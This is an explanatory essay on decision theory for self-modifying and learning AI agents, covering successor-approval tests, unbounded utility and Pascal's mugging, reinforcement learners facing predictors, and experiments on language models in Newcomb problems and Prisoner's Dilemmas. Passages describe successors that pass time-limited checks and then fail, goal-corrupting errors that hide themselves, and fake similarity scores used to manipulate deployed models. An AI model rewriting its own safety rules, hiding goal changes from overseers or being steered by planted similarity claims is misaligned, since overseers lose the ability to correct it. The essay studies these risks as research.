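Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a test that rejects everything is sound. An agent that accepts a replacement only when it can prove the replacement is better also has a sound test, if its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues show that such a test must miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a replacement is better requires proving that the current program scores 0. Some programs score 0 because they run forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for all of them.

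This result rules out a perfect automatic test but still allows a good one. For any given patch, someone can write a test that handles it correctly, so the result doesn't show that an agent must reject any particular good patch. That test will fail on some other program, but perhaps only on one that an adversary would write. The Löbian obstacle is stronger evidence of a lasting blind spot, because it stops a proof-based agent from approving even a plain copy of itself.

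### Testing over a limited time

Both guarantees hold again if the test considers a limited number of proposals and scores programs only on what they do within a time limit. A program can then run every proposal to see how it scores. The replacement that defeated the test now scores 0, because running the test takes longer than the time limit and the replacement is cut off before it finishes.

In July, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) had proposed a design with such a limit in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Their program simulates its own code for a fixed number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version. It relies on what they call "approximate successor trust", which covers only the period it can simulate, instead of trying to prove that its successor is trustworthy without qualification. They accept that such a program cannot guarantee finding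 the best possible successor and can only approach it as the period grows longer.

For the dam, this would mean simulating a successor for, say, ten years and accepting it if the valley doesn't flood. A successor that saved money by neglecting the concrete might pass this test and then let the dam fail in the eleventh year.

Moser and colleagues prove that such losses can also accumulate over many rewrites. In one example, which needs no adversary, an agent can solve ten tasks but takes longer than the time limit on each, so it scores 0. Each rewrite makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. After five rewrites, its score has risen at every step, from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks, however long it is given. Occasional retests with a longer limit would reveal the loss, but nobody yet knows how fast the loss could grow if the program that proposes the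 rewrites adapted to the retest schedule.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their theorems that safety rules should be enforced from outside the program, where it cannot change them. They think only human oversight can do this at present. They reason that a program that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite any safety rule in it, and that it cannot in general foresee what its modifications will lead to.

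### Whether a capable reasoner needs formal self-trust

Paul Christiano took part in a workshop that refined the 2013 research on tiling agents, but he doubts that the problem matters much for safety. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post from his AI control blog on Arbital, he grants that an agent can't formally trust its own reasoning, which makes it puzzling why the agent should value even its own continued existence. But he argues that an agent that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do can also estimate how well things would go if a particular successor existed. It won't predictably overestimate or underestimate this, so it will build the successor when it should.

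Christiano points out that people manage without formal self-trust. They trust their own judgement to the extent that it has served them well, much as they trust a wise colleague. On this view, an agent's own opinion is evidence that further evidence can override. For example, someone who learns "you assign Y a probability of 49%, and Y is true" starts believing Y. An agent like this could come to rely on T because T's theorems keep turning out right. Christiano also expects it to learn any valid form of reasoning that its designers left out, as long as that reasoning helps it make correct predictions.

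Those who favour proof reply that ordinary judgement is not reliable enough for a long series of rewrites. If an agent modifies itself a billion times, and each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, it should expect about a thousand corruptions. To have a 90% chance of avoiding them all, it would need to keep the risk from each change to about one in ten billion. Anything short of formal proof seems unlikely to justify such confidence.

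Christiano thinks the number of rewrites that matter is closer to ten. Ten successive improvements of 30% make a system more than thirteen times as productive, and by then its earlier design work is obsolete. If each of the ten carries a 1% risk, there is a 90% chance that all go well. Small changes can wait until there are enough to install together, and earlier versions can monitor how later ones behave. He worries most about errors that change an agent's goals and also lead it to hide the change. He expects these to be much rarer than ordinary bugs, which usually make a program fail openly.

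His estimate of the number of rewrites seems more realistic than assuming a billion independent gambles, particularly since the risks are not independent. If the only doubt is whether T is consistent, for example, the same doubt applies to every generation and does not grow with each rewrite. His expectation that errors will become apparent is weaker, because earlier versions can catch only the errors they know how to look for.

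One participant in the online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* conceded that whoever builds advanced AI may solve the problem as a side effect of other work, but still thought it worth studying because it is precise enough for researchers to tell whether a proposed solution works.

Christiano's argument applies to agents that already weigh evidence about themselves. It doesn't help an agent built to require proof, because that agent would first have to prove that it is safe to become the kind he describes. The argument also assumes that the agent evaluates its options correctly. A causal agent facing retro-blackmail treats the blackmailer's prediction as fixed, so it will decline the patch even if it can predict exactly what its patched self would do and has complete confidence in its goals.

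## Why an agent with unbounded utility never stops gambling

An agent whose utility function has no upper limit can lose everything even in a game with no predictor, no copies and no doubt about the odds.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of happy years ahead of it, so that the millionth year counts for as much as the first. It has one year left. Someone offers it a bet that doubles its remaining years with probability 0.51 and otherwise kills it at once, and it may repeat the bet as often as it likes. The bet is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 years, slightly more than the year it has, so the agent accepts. If it wins, it compares 2 years with 0.51 × 4 = 2.04 and accepts again. Every round multiplies its expected utility by 1.02:

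| Rounds | Chance of surviving | Years if it survives | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.4 in a million | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

The agent's chance of surviving n rounds is 0.51ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so an agent that never stops dies with probability 1. On average it wins about once before it dies. The expected number of years still rises with each round, because the prize grows faster than the chance of survival falls.

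### Why planning ahead does not help

The agent could try to choose a stopping point in advance. A plan to stop after n wins is worth 1.02ⁿ years, so stopping after 20 wins is worth 1.486 years and stopping after 21 is worth 1.516. Every stopping point is worse than the next one, and never stopping is worth 0, so there is no best plan. If the agent plans to stop after 20 wins and wins all 20, it has 1,048,576 years but values one more round at about 1,069,548, so it keeps playing unless something has bound it to the plan.

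*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which each choice in an infinite sequence looks reasonable, but the sequence converges on a final choice whose utility is far below the limit of the earlier choices' utilities.

Predicting its own behaviour doesn't help the agent either, because no prediction is consistent with choosing well at every round. Suppose refusing a round ends the game. If the agent expects to stop at some later round, it should accept now, because the later stopping point is worth more. If it expects never to stop, it should refuse now and keep what it has. But if it accepted, it would have the same reason to refuse at the next round, so it was wrong to expect never to stop.

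The procrastinating agent that leaves a button for tomorrow's version of itself has a similar problem, which can arise without chance. Casper imagines a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but costs a fixed amount to maintain. Waiting always looks better than using it, so the agent pays for maintenance forever and gets nothing. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, a draft of their 2004 paper on Satan's apple, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening before the man can collect his reward, and the man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

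### The St. Petersburg game

The standard example of trouble with unbounded utility is the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The player receives 2 units of utility if tails comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. An agent with unbounded utility would give up any finite amount of utility to play, although it is certain to win only a finite amount.

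Suppose the agent holds tickets for two independent games. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that whatever the first game pays, the agent would rather have the second ticket than the winnings, even though it had no reason to prefer either ticket before playing. Casper describes how someone could use this preference to take the agent's money. After each game, they offer the agent another in exchange for its winnings and a fee, and the agent accepts every time.

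Vann McGee constructed a Dutch book against such agents, which Arntzenius and colleagues retell with Bill Gates as the victim. A coin will again be tossed until it lands tails, and Gates may take any of an endless list of bets:

| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −$10 | +$21 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −$22 |
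| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Every bet is favourable. Bet 2, for example, is worth ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4 = $0.25. But the win on each bet is $1 less than the loss on the next, so anyone who takes them all loses $1 wherever the first tails comes. (Bet 1 also loses $1 if tails never comes.)

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that any finite number of these bets is worth taking, but that infinitely many good bets can make a bad package. They conclude that a Dutch book with infinitely many bets does not show that its victim is irrational. This is a fair answer to McGee, but the 51% bet is a problem even over finitely many rounds, since an agent who keeps taking it is almost certain to be dead after 20.

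### Whether binding would save the agent

Each piece of Satan's apple is worth taking, but Arntzenius and colleagues explain why Eve need not take them all if she decides about all the pieces at once. Suppose someone's green trousers go better with any combination of other clothes than her other trousers do. If she has finitely many outfits, one is best, and it must include the green trousers. If she has infinitely many, there may be no best outfit, and this argument for wearing the green trousers fails. Eve likewise has no best set of pieces, so she may choose a large finite number of them.

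"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" accepts that if Eve decides piece by piece, and is sure that no choice will influence the later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece and lose Eden. The same argument applies to the 51% bet if the offers keep coming whatever the agent does. If the agent will accept infinitely many later offers, it will die anyway. If it will accept only finitely many, accepting this one too multiplies its expected years by 1.02.

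Eve could save herself by binding herself to a large finite number of pieces, but binding helps the gambler much less. Arntzenius and colleagues compare two people whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. For the first, there is a limit to how good a longer life can be, so "pick a large number" is useful advice because a large enough number brings that person close to the limit. For the second, every year is worth the same, so there is no limit to get close to. The gambler has the further problem that aiming for a large number of wins will almost certainly kill it. If it binds itself to stop after 1,000 wins, the plan gives it an expected 398 million years or so, but its chance of surviving to receive any of them is about 1 in 10²⁹².

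The binding must also leave no chance of a lapse. In a note credited to Jamie Dreier, Arntzenius and colleagues suppose that Eve has a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others. Over an infinite number of offers, she is certain to take infinitely many pieces. A gambler with the same small chance of lapsing at every round would be certain to die.

### Why the agent rejects a cap

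The obvious remedy is to cap the agent's utility, so that years beyond the thousandth add nothing to it. A successor with this cap would stop after nine wins, when it had 512 years, because another round would be worth only 0.51 × 1,000 = 510.

The present agent uses its own uncapped function to decide whether to build this successor. Suppose the bet is available for at most 1,000 rounds. The capped successor would produce 1.02⁹ = 1.195 expected years, while the uncapped agent would play every round, for 398 million expected years. The agent therefore sees the cap as an enormous loss and rejects it, even though it knows that it will almost certainly die. Casper makes the general point that changes to an agent's reward function typically rank poorly under the function it already has.

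The agent might accept a cap if the bet were available forever. If it foresaw that it would never stop betting, it would value its current code at 0, which is less than the 1.195 it would expect with the cap. But it would want the cap only as a way to stop, and would prefer a higher one. A cap of 2,000 years would make the successor stop after ten wins, which is worth 1.219, and a cap of 4,000 years would be worth even more.

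This is therefore a less clear case of a blind spot than retro-blackmail. In the endless game, the agent fails by its own standard, because it ends up with nothing and would have done better by stopping after any finite number of rounds. In the game of 1,000 rounds, it maximizes expected utility, and someone who shares its values can say that it has made no mistake. A critic has to argue that accepting near-certain death for a vast prize is a bad choice, and the agent's utility function gives it no reason to agree.

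A cap on utility would not be enough if the agent still gave some weight to the uncapped function. Suppose it is 99% confident in the capped function and 1% confident in the uncapped one, and weights them by those probabilities. A plan to play 250 rounds is worth about 141 years on the uncapped function, so it scores at least 1.41, compared with 1.195 for stopping after nine wins. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that if an agent handles its uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, and gives any weight to a theory with unbounded utility, its own utility is also unbounded.

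### Pascal's mugging

A stranger can exploit such an agent with only a promise. He asks for all its savings, which would buy it one happy year, and promises to use secret powers to give it 10²¹ happy years in return. The agent thinks there is only one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth. But 10²¹ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10, so it expects ten happy years if it pays and one if it keeps its savings, and it pays. If the agent had been more sceptical, he could have promised more years.

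This is called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument for betting on the existence of God. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites Nick Bostrom's 2009 paper "Pascal's mugging" as a compelling attempt to show that such reasoning leads to absurdity.

The agent could defend itself by becoming more sceptical as the promises grow. This works if a promise that is ten times larger always seems at least ten times less likely to be true, because the stranger then gains nothing by raising the offer. If the agent's doubts grow any more slowly, it will accept the offer once the promise is large enough.

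The swindler could also promise infinitely many years. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, anyone who would give up a sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize must also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to every finite one. Such an agent could refuse the swindler only if it gave his promise a probability of exactly zero. In Beckstead and Thomas's own example, a future civilisation has become nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and must divide its resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If it reasons like this, it will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and keep searching even as success looks less likely.

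### Capping utility or ignoring small chances

Some philosophers propose ignoring any outcome that is improbable enough. An agent that does this can turn down Pascal's mugger, and so can an agent whose utility is capped. If the cap is 1,000 years, a one in 10²⁰ chance of any reward is worth practically nothing.

The two remedies work differently in the 51% bet. An agent that ignores chances below one in a million plans to stop after 20 wins, because the chance of winning 21 times is 0.7 in a million, below its cut-off. But if it does win 20 times, its chance of winning the next round is 51%, so it keeps playing. It would have paid beforehand to bind itself to its plan, which makes this a foreseen failure. An agent with capped utility doesn't need to bind itself, because it decides when to stop based on how much it already has.

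Even so, only a low cap protects the agent. With a cap of a million years, the agent stops after 19 wins, and its chance of reaching that point is 2.8 in a million. Limiting utility also doesn't solve every problem with infinite sequences of choices. Eve still loses Eden, even though the utilities of her possible outcomes all lie between −10 and 1.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that any way of avoiding these gambles has a drawback. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹. A theory must imply either that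 the last ticket is better than the first, that some exchange along the way is not an improvement, or that each ticket is better than the one before while the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with the first implication "reckless" and those with the second "timid".

Capping an agent's utility makes her timid about pursuing large gains. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years bring her very close to the cap, and she must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but the misery on tails lasts one second longer. With capped utility, she should choose the first, because the extra years add less to her utility than the extra second of misery takes away.

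If the cap applies to the value of the whole world, her choices also depend on things she can't affect. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter if enough good had already happened in remote galaxies. Wilkinson similarly objects that the history of ancient Egypt could determine which of two present actions is better. A cap can even favour long shots. Suppose that, in a near-perfect society, one act would help everyone, and another would help a few people, but only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. The second act could be worth more, because the world is far from its limit only if the theory is true.

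Ignoring small chances causes other problems. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, so a simple version of the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by setting aside the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This version agrees with ordinary expected value on bets like the coin toss. But close to the cut-off, it ranks a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives no higher than a very slightly larger chance of creating one. It also allows gambles that are barely less extreme than those it forbids. With a cut-off of 0.00001, an agent following the rule would still give up any sure thing for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite prize.

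### Why some philosophers accept the gambles

Wilkinson thinks these costs are worse than accepting the long shots. He defends what he calls fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. In one of his examples, fanaticism implies that it is better for a donor to spend $2,000 on research with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future than on malaria nets that would certainly save a life.

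Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong to him too, but he doubts intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up one of two plausible principles. The first is that multiplying every outcome by the same number should not change which option is better. The capped agent violates this because it accepts a 51% chance of doubling one year but refuses the same chance of doubling 512. The second, which a cut-off violates, is that a tiny change in probability should not completely change how good a gamble is.

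Fanaticism requires only that some prize be large enough, and doubling may not be, so a fanatic need not play the 51% bet for ever. Someone who maximises expected value faces more pressure to play. A common argument for maximising expected value is that it pays off in the long run. Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few decisions for the extreme gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that in ethics the relevant decisions include everyone's. If a billion agents each played 20 independent rounds of the 51% bet, about 1,400 would survive, and together they would have about 1.49 billion years, up from the group's original billion. This reply depends on the gambles being separate, because if a single agent staked everyone's future on the same 20 rounds, no other gambles could make up for the almost certain loss.

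## How trained AI systems behave when their choices are predicted

The agents discussed so far follow rules that someone wrote down. Engineers train most AI systems instead, usually without reference to causal or evidential decision theory. One can still have a predictor forecast a trained system's choices and check which theory those choices fit.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when the rewards depend on a prediction of the program's behaviour.

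They study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings. When the program faces the same decision again and again, it updates its estimate for an action each time it takes that action:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. If the old estimate is 4, α is 0.1 and the reward is 10, the new estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. The program mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries the others in case their estimates are wrong.

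In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the program's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action, but not how any particular random choice will turn out. If the program takes one box with probability p, she fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are:

- Rounds in which it takes one box: 10p
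- Rounds in which it takes both: 10p + 5
- All rounds together: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5p + 5

Always taking one box therefore earns 10 a round, and always taking both earns 5. But however often the program takes one box, it averages 5 more in the rounds where it takes both. Suppose it starts by taking one box 90% of the time. It averages 9 in those rounds and 14 in the others, so it learns to take both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and the program's average reward falls from 9.5 towards 5. The program ends up behaving like an agent that follows causal decision theory.

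The same program would learn the opposite behavior if the predictor foresaw each individual choice with a fixed accuracy, as she does in most presentations of the problem. At 99% accuracy, taking one box earns an average of 9.9 and taking both earns an average of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 15 = 5.1, so the program learns to take one box, as EDT recommends. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program's choices can look random even though anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

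They use self-driving cars to show how this could matter in practice. Suppose a company lets a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the careful days may look clearly better. If the company then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of being known as a careful driver.

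Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner settles on a policy, keeps trying every action and ends up with accurate estimates, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner takes is the best one given that policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in their Newcomb problem. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always has the same policy, the learner can settle only on defection.

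A learner that stops exploring is less constrained. The actions it keeps taking must be equally good, but the ones it has abandoned may be better, so it could settle on taking one box. It would then earn 10 a round because it no longer tested what two boxes would bring. Avoiding an action would therefore benefit the learner here, although it makes an agent lose at the Troll Bridge.

The learner that ends up taking both boxes cannot repair the failure by examining its estimates. It estimates the value of each action but not of each policy, so it has no record of what a consistent one-boxer would earn. A designer could have it learn the value of whole policies instead. Bell and colleagues note that, in earlier research, such learners settled on the available policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

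The overseer who assigns an agent's rewards can also influence which decision theory the agent's behaviour fits. Oesterheld (2019) distinguishes the theory an agent uses to maximise its reward from the theory its overseer uses to judge its actions. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who reasons evidentially and hasn't looked inside the boxes would give a higher reward for taking one box. An agent that cares only about reward would then take one box even if it followed CDT, because its choice causes the overseer's judgement.

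### Learners that never settle

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death visits each city with the same probability as the traveller. Choosing each city with equal probability each day is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, earning 5 on average. A common kind of learner, called epsilon-greedy, nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries another. It never gives the two cities equal probability, so it cannot settle on this policy. Even if it spent half its days in each city over the long run, it would strongly favour one city on any given day, so Death would usually be there too and the learner would earn close to nothing.

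Another kind, the softmax learner, gradually shifts its probabilities towards the actions with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested it in a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. It reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as the randomness in its behaviour decreased slowly enough.

But softmax learners don't always settle either. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each one a third of the time. Whenever the learner gets close to this policy, the rewards push it away. They prove that, under conditions that softmax learners can meet, the learner almost surely never settles.

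A simpler game is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper usually wins when the learner occasionally tries it. The learner then switches to paper, later to scissors for the same reason, and eventually back to rock. In five simulated runs, epsilon-greedy learners kept changing moves in this way, staying on each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues believe that neither kind of learner can settle in this game, but they have not proved it.

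The learner would do worse here if it settled. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns an average of (1 + 0 − 10) ÷ 3 = −3, the lowest of any policy. Always playing rock would draw every time and earn 0. A learner that cycles through the moves, playing each for a long spell, also mostly draws, so it loses little.

Researchers can test agents even more thoroughly by giving the environment a copy of the agent. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that runs a copy to find out what the agent would do if every reward so far had been zero. Such environments can depend on what the agent would do after an entirely different history, not just after a different latest observation, as in Bell and colleagues' environments.

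### Planning for the worst case

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer could protect itself by considering a range of probabilities and judging each option by the one that is worst for that option. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple learning agent built on a similar principle. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot fully describe the world in any of their hypotheses. The agent keeps a set of models, calculates each policy's expected reward under every model, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

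Aryal and colleagues tested it on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A predictor with accuracy a reads the agent's policy. Raising the agent's probability of taking one box raises the chance that the opaque box is full by (2a − 1) times as much. Taking one box is therefore the better policy when 10 × (2a − 1) is more than 1, or when a is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, and earned the best possible average.

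Aryal and colleagues' result is weak evidence that planning for the worst case helps against predictors, because they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent had nothing to learn and nothing uncertain to be pessimistic about. An ordinary agent with the same information would choose the same policies if it compared the expected rewards of whole policies. Aryal and colleagues say that a causal agent would do worse and that an evidential agent would take one box for a different reason, but they did not run either agent. Bell and colleagues' learners had a harder task because they had to work from the rewards alone.

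Pessimism matters more in another experiment, which has no predictor. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first lever also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000, while in a safe world there is no penalty. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The ordinary Bayesian agents do, and Aryal and colleagues started some of them with an accurate probability and others with a badly mistaken one.

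Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows which world it is in. The "greedy" agents choose the lever with the higher expected value, while the "sampling" agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on that:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
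| 99% | Bayesian, greedy, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, sampling, expects 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the losses from badly underestimating the danger, but it does no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with an accurate starting belief. When nearly every world is safe, its caution makes its regret about a hundred times as large.

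The same caution can keep the agent from learning. In a third experiment, each lever's chance of paying can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second because its worst case is better, and it would continue even if the first lever paid more in every round it observed. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive. If there is no adversary, the agent loses money indefinitely, and nothing in its rule would make it change. An updateless agent that keeps paying after it has seen a two-tailed coin is in a similar position.

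### What language models know

Large language models learn mostly from human writing, which includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. A model may therefore be able to describe what each decision theory recommends without preferring any of them, and it may state a preference that it does not act on.

*GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas* describes an early, informal trial in which Casper got GPT-4 to give exploitable answers to XOR blackmail and several other problems. However, he agreed that it was probably better to think of the model as a text predictor than as an agent.

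Oesterheld and colleagues published a more systematic test, now called DTBench, in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the test contains 537 multiple-choice questions on Newcomblike problems. Of these, 407 test competence and have objectively correct answers. For example, what EDT recommends in a given case does not depend on which theory one prefers. The other 130 cover attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answers.

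*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the competence questions right, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. That leaves little room for improvement on this test, so when a leading model handles a predictor badly, the cause is probably not an inability to follow the standard arguments. A committed causal decision theorist could get every competence question right and still pay the retro-blackmailer.

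### What they say they prefer

Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models with higher scores on the study's competence questions were more likely to favour taking one box, as were those with higher scores on general tests. Anthropic also found, in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

This trend doesn't show that EDT is correct. More capable models may be better at recognising a good argument, or their answers may reflect more of the opinions of people who write about decision theory online. Copying the majority view of specialists wouldn't explain the trend, since decision theorists in the 2020 survey of philosophers favoured taking two boxes by a wide margin.

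A preference for one box also fits more than one theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) describes informal trials with seven models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven said they would take one box. Six also said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and the seventh declined to give a personal answer. Functional decision theory recommends both choices, but so does EDT for an agent that uses the tickle defence.

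The post then replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001, so that the opaque box could hold only one dollar more than the transparent one. Assuming a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT now recommends both boxes, as CDT always did, and would recommend one box only if the predictor's accuracy were above about 99.95%. DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes. Grok 4 did nearly the same calculation as DeepSeek but still recommended one box, which none of the theories discussed here would support at this predictor's accuracy. It may have learned that one box is the right answer to Newcomb's problem without learning when the reasons for it apply. However, these were single conversations, and the models' stated confidence changed with small changes in wording.

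Claude Opus 4.7's stated preferences on the DTBench attitude questions lean towards EDT but do not follow any one theory consistently. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, examined 17 on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. If the model had been following functional decision theory, the two theories should have disagreed on most of these questions, but they agree on 13. One of the 13 was equivalent to a smoking lesion problem in which both theories recommend smoking, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking.

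Cooper left out another 16 disagreements because the questions also involved other issues. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an assistant notices that a colleague's machine-learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal agent than an evidential one. The model answered no all four times when asked whether the assistant must warn her. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but it could equally reflect a view about what assistants are obliged to mention.

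### What they do in a game

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma instead of asking for their preferences, which a model can state without consequence. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each similarity level.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, also defected at 0% similarity but cooperated more as similarity rose, and were cooperating every time by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven out of ten decisions, then less as similarity rose further, until it always defected.

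Evidential reasoning would explain why the six changed their moves. With the payoffs from the copied program's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Some models treated the similarity figure s as the probability that the other player would make the same move. If a player who doesn't match makes the opposite move, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3 × (1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 0.75. More often, the models assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. Cooperating is then still worth 2s, but defecting is always worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5.

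The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning. Nearly all of it appealed to the player's own score, and very little to the total for both players. Arguments that similar reasoners should expect to make the same choice became more common as the similarity rose. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal agent would.

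Most of the models were poor at judging whether the score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from one of ten sources, ranging from moral dilemmas to random coin tosses. The source made little difference to how much they cooperated. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that agreement between random sequences doesn't help predict how another player will act, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped defecting at the highest scores once it was told of any source.

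EDT does not recommend cooperating on the basis of a meaningless number, so these are mistakes about evidence, not failures of the theory. They could still do serious harm, and Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use false similarity scores to manipulate AI systems already in use.

The models also played each other using measured similarity. When similarity was measured by how often two models gave the same answers on a difficult academic exam, the similarity scores were low and the models nearly always defected, averaging 1.02 points. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. The models judged themselves much more alike than their exam answers indicated, and cooperated more as a result. This overestimate helped them when both cooperated, but it would also let a model that always defects exploit a cooperative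 one.

These results are hard to compare with the models' stated preferences because the tests mostly used different models. ChatGPT 5.2 said it would take one box, and GPT-5.4 mini defected against a player described as 100% similar, but this doesn't show that either model is inconsistent. A better test would give one model a single problem and ask what EDT recommends, which choice the model favours and what it will do. To look for a blind spot, researchers would also have to offer the model a change to how it makes choices, which none of these experiments did.

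### A superhuman player that loses to a trick

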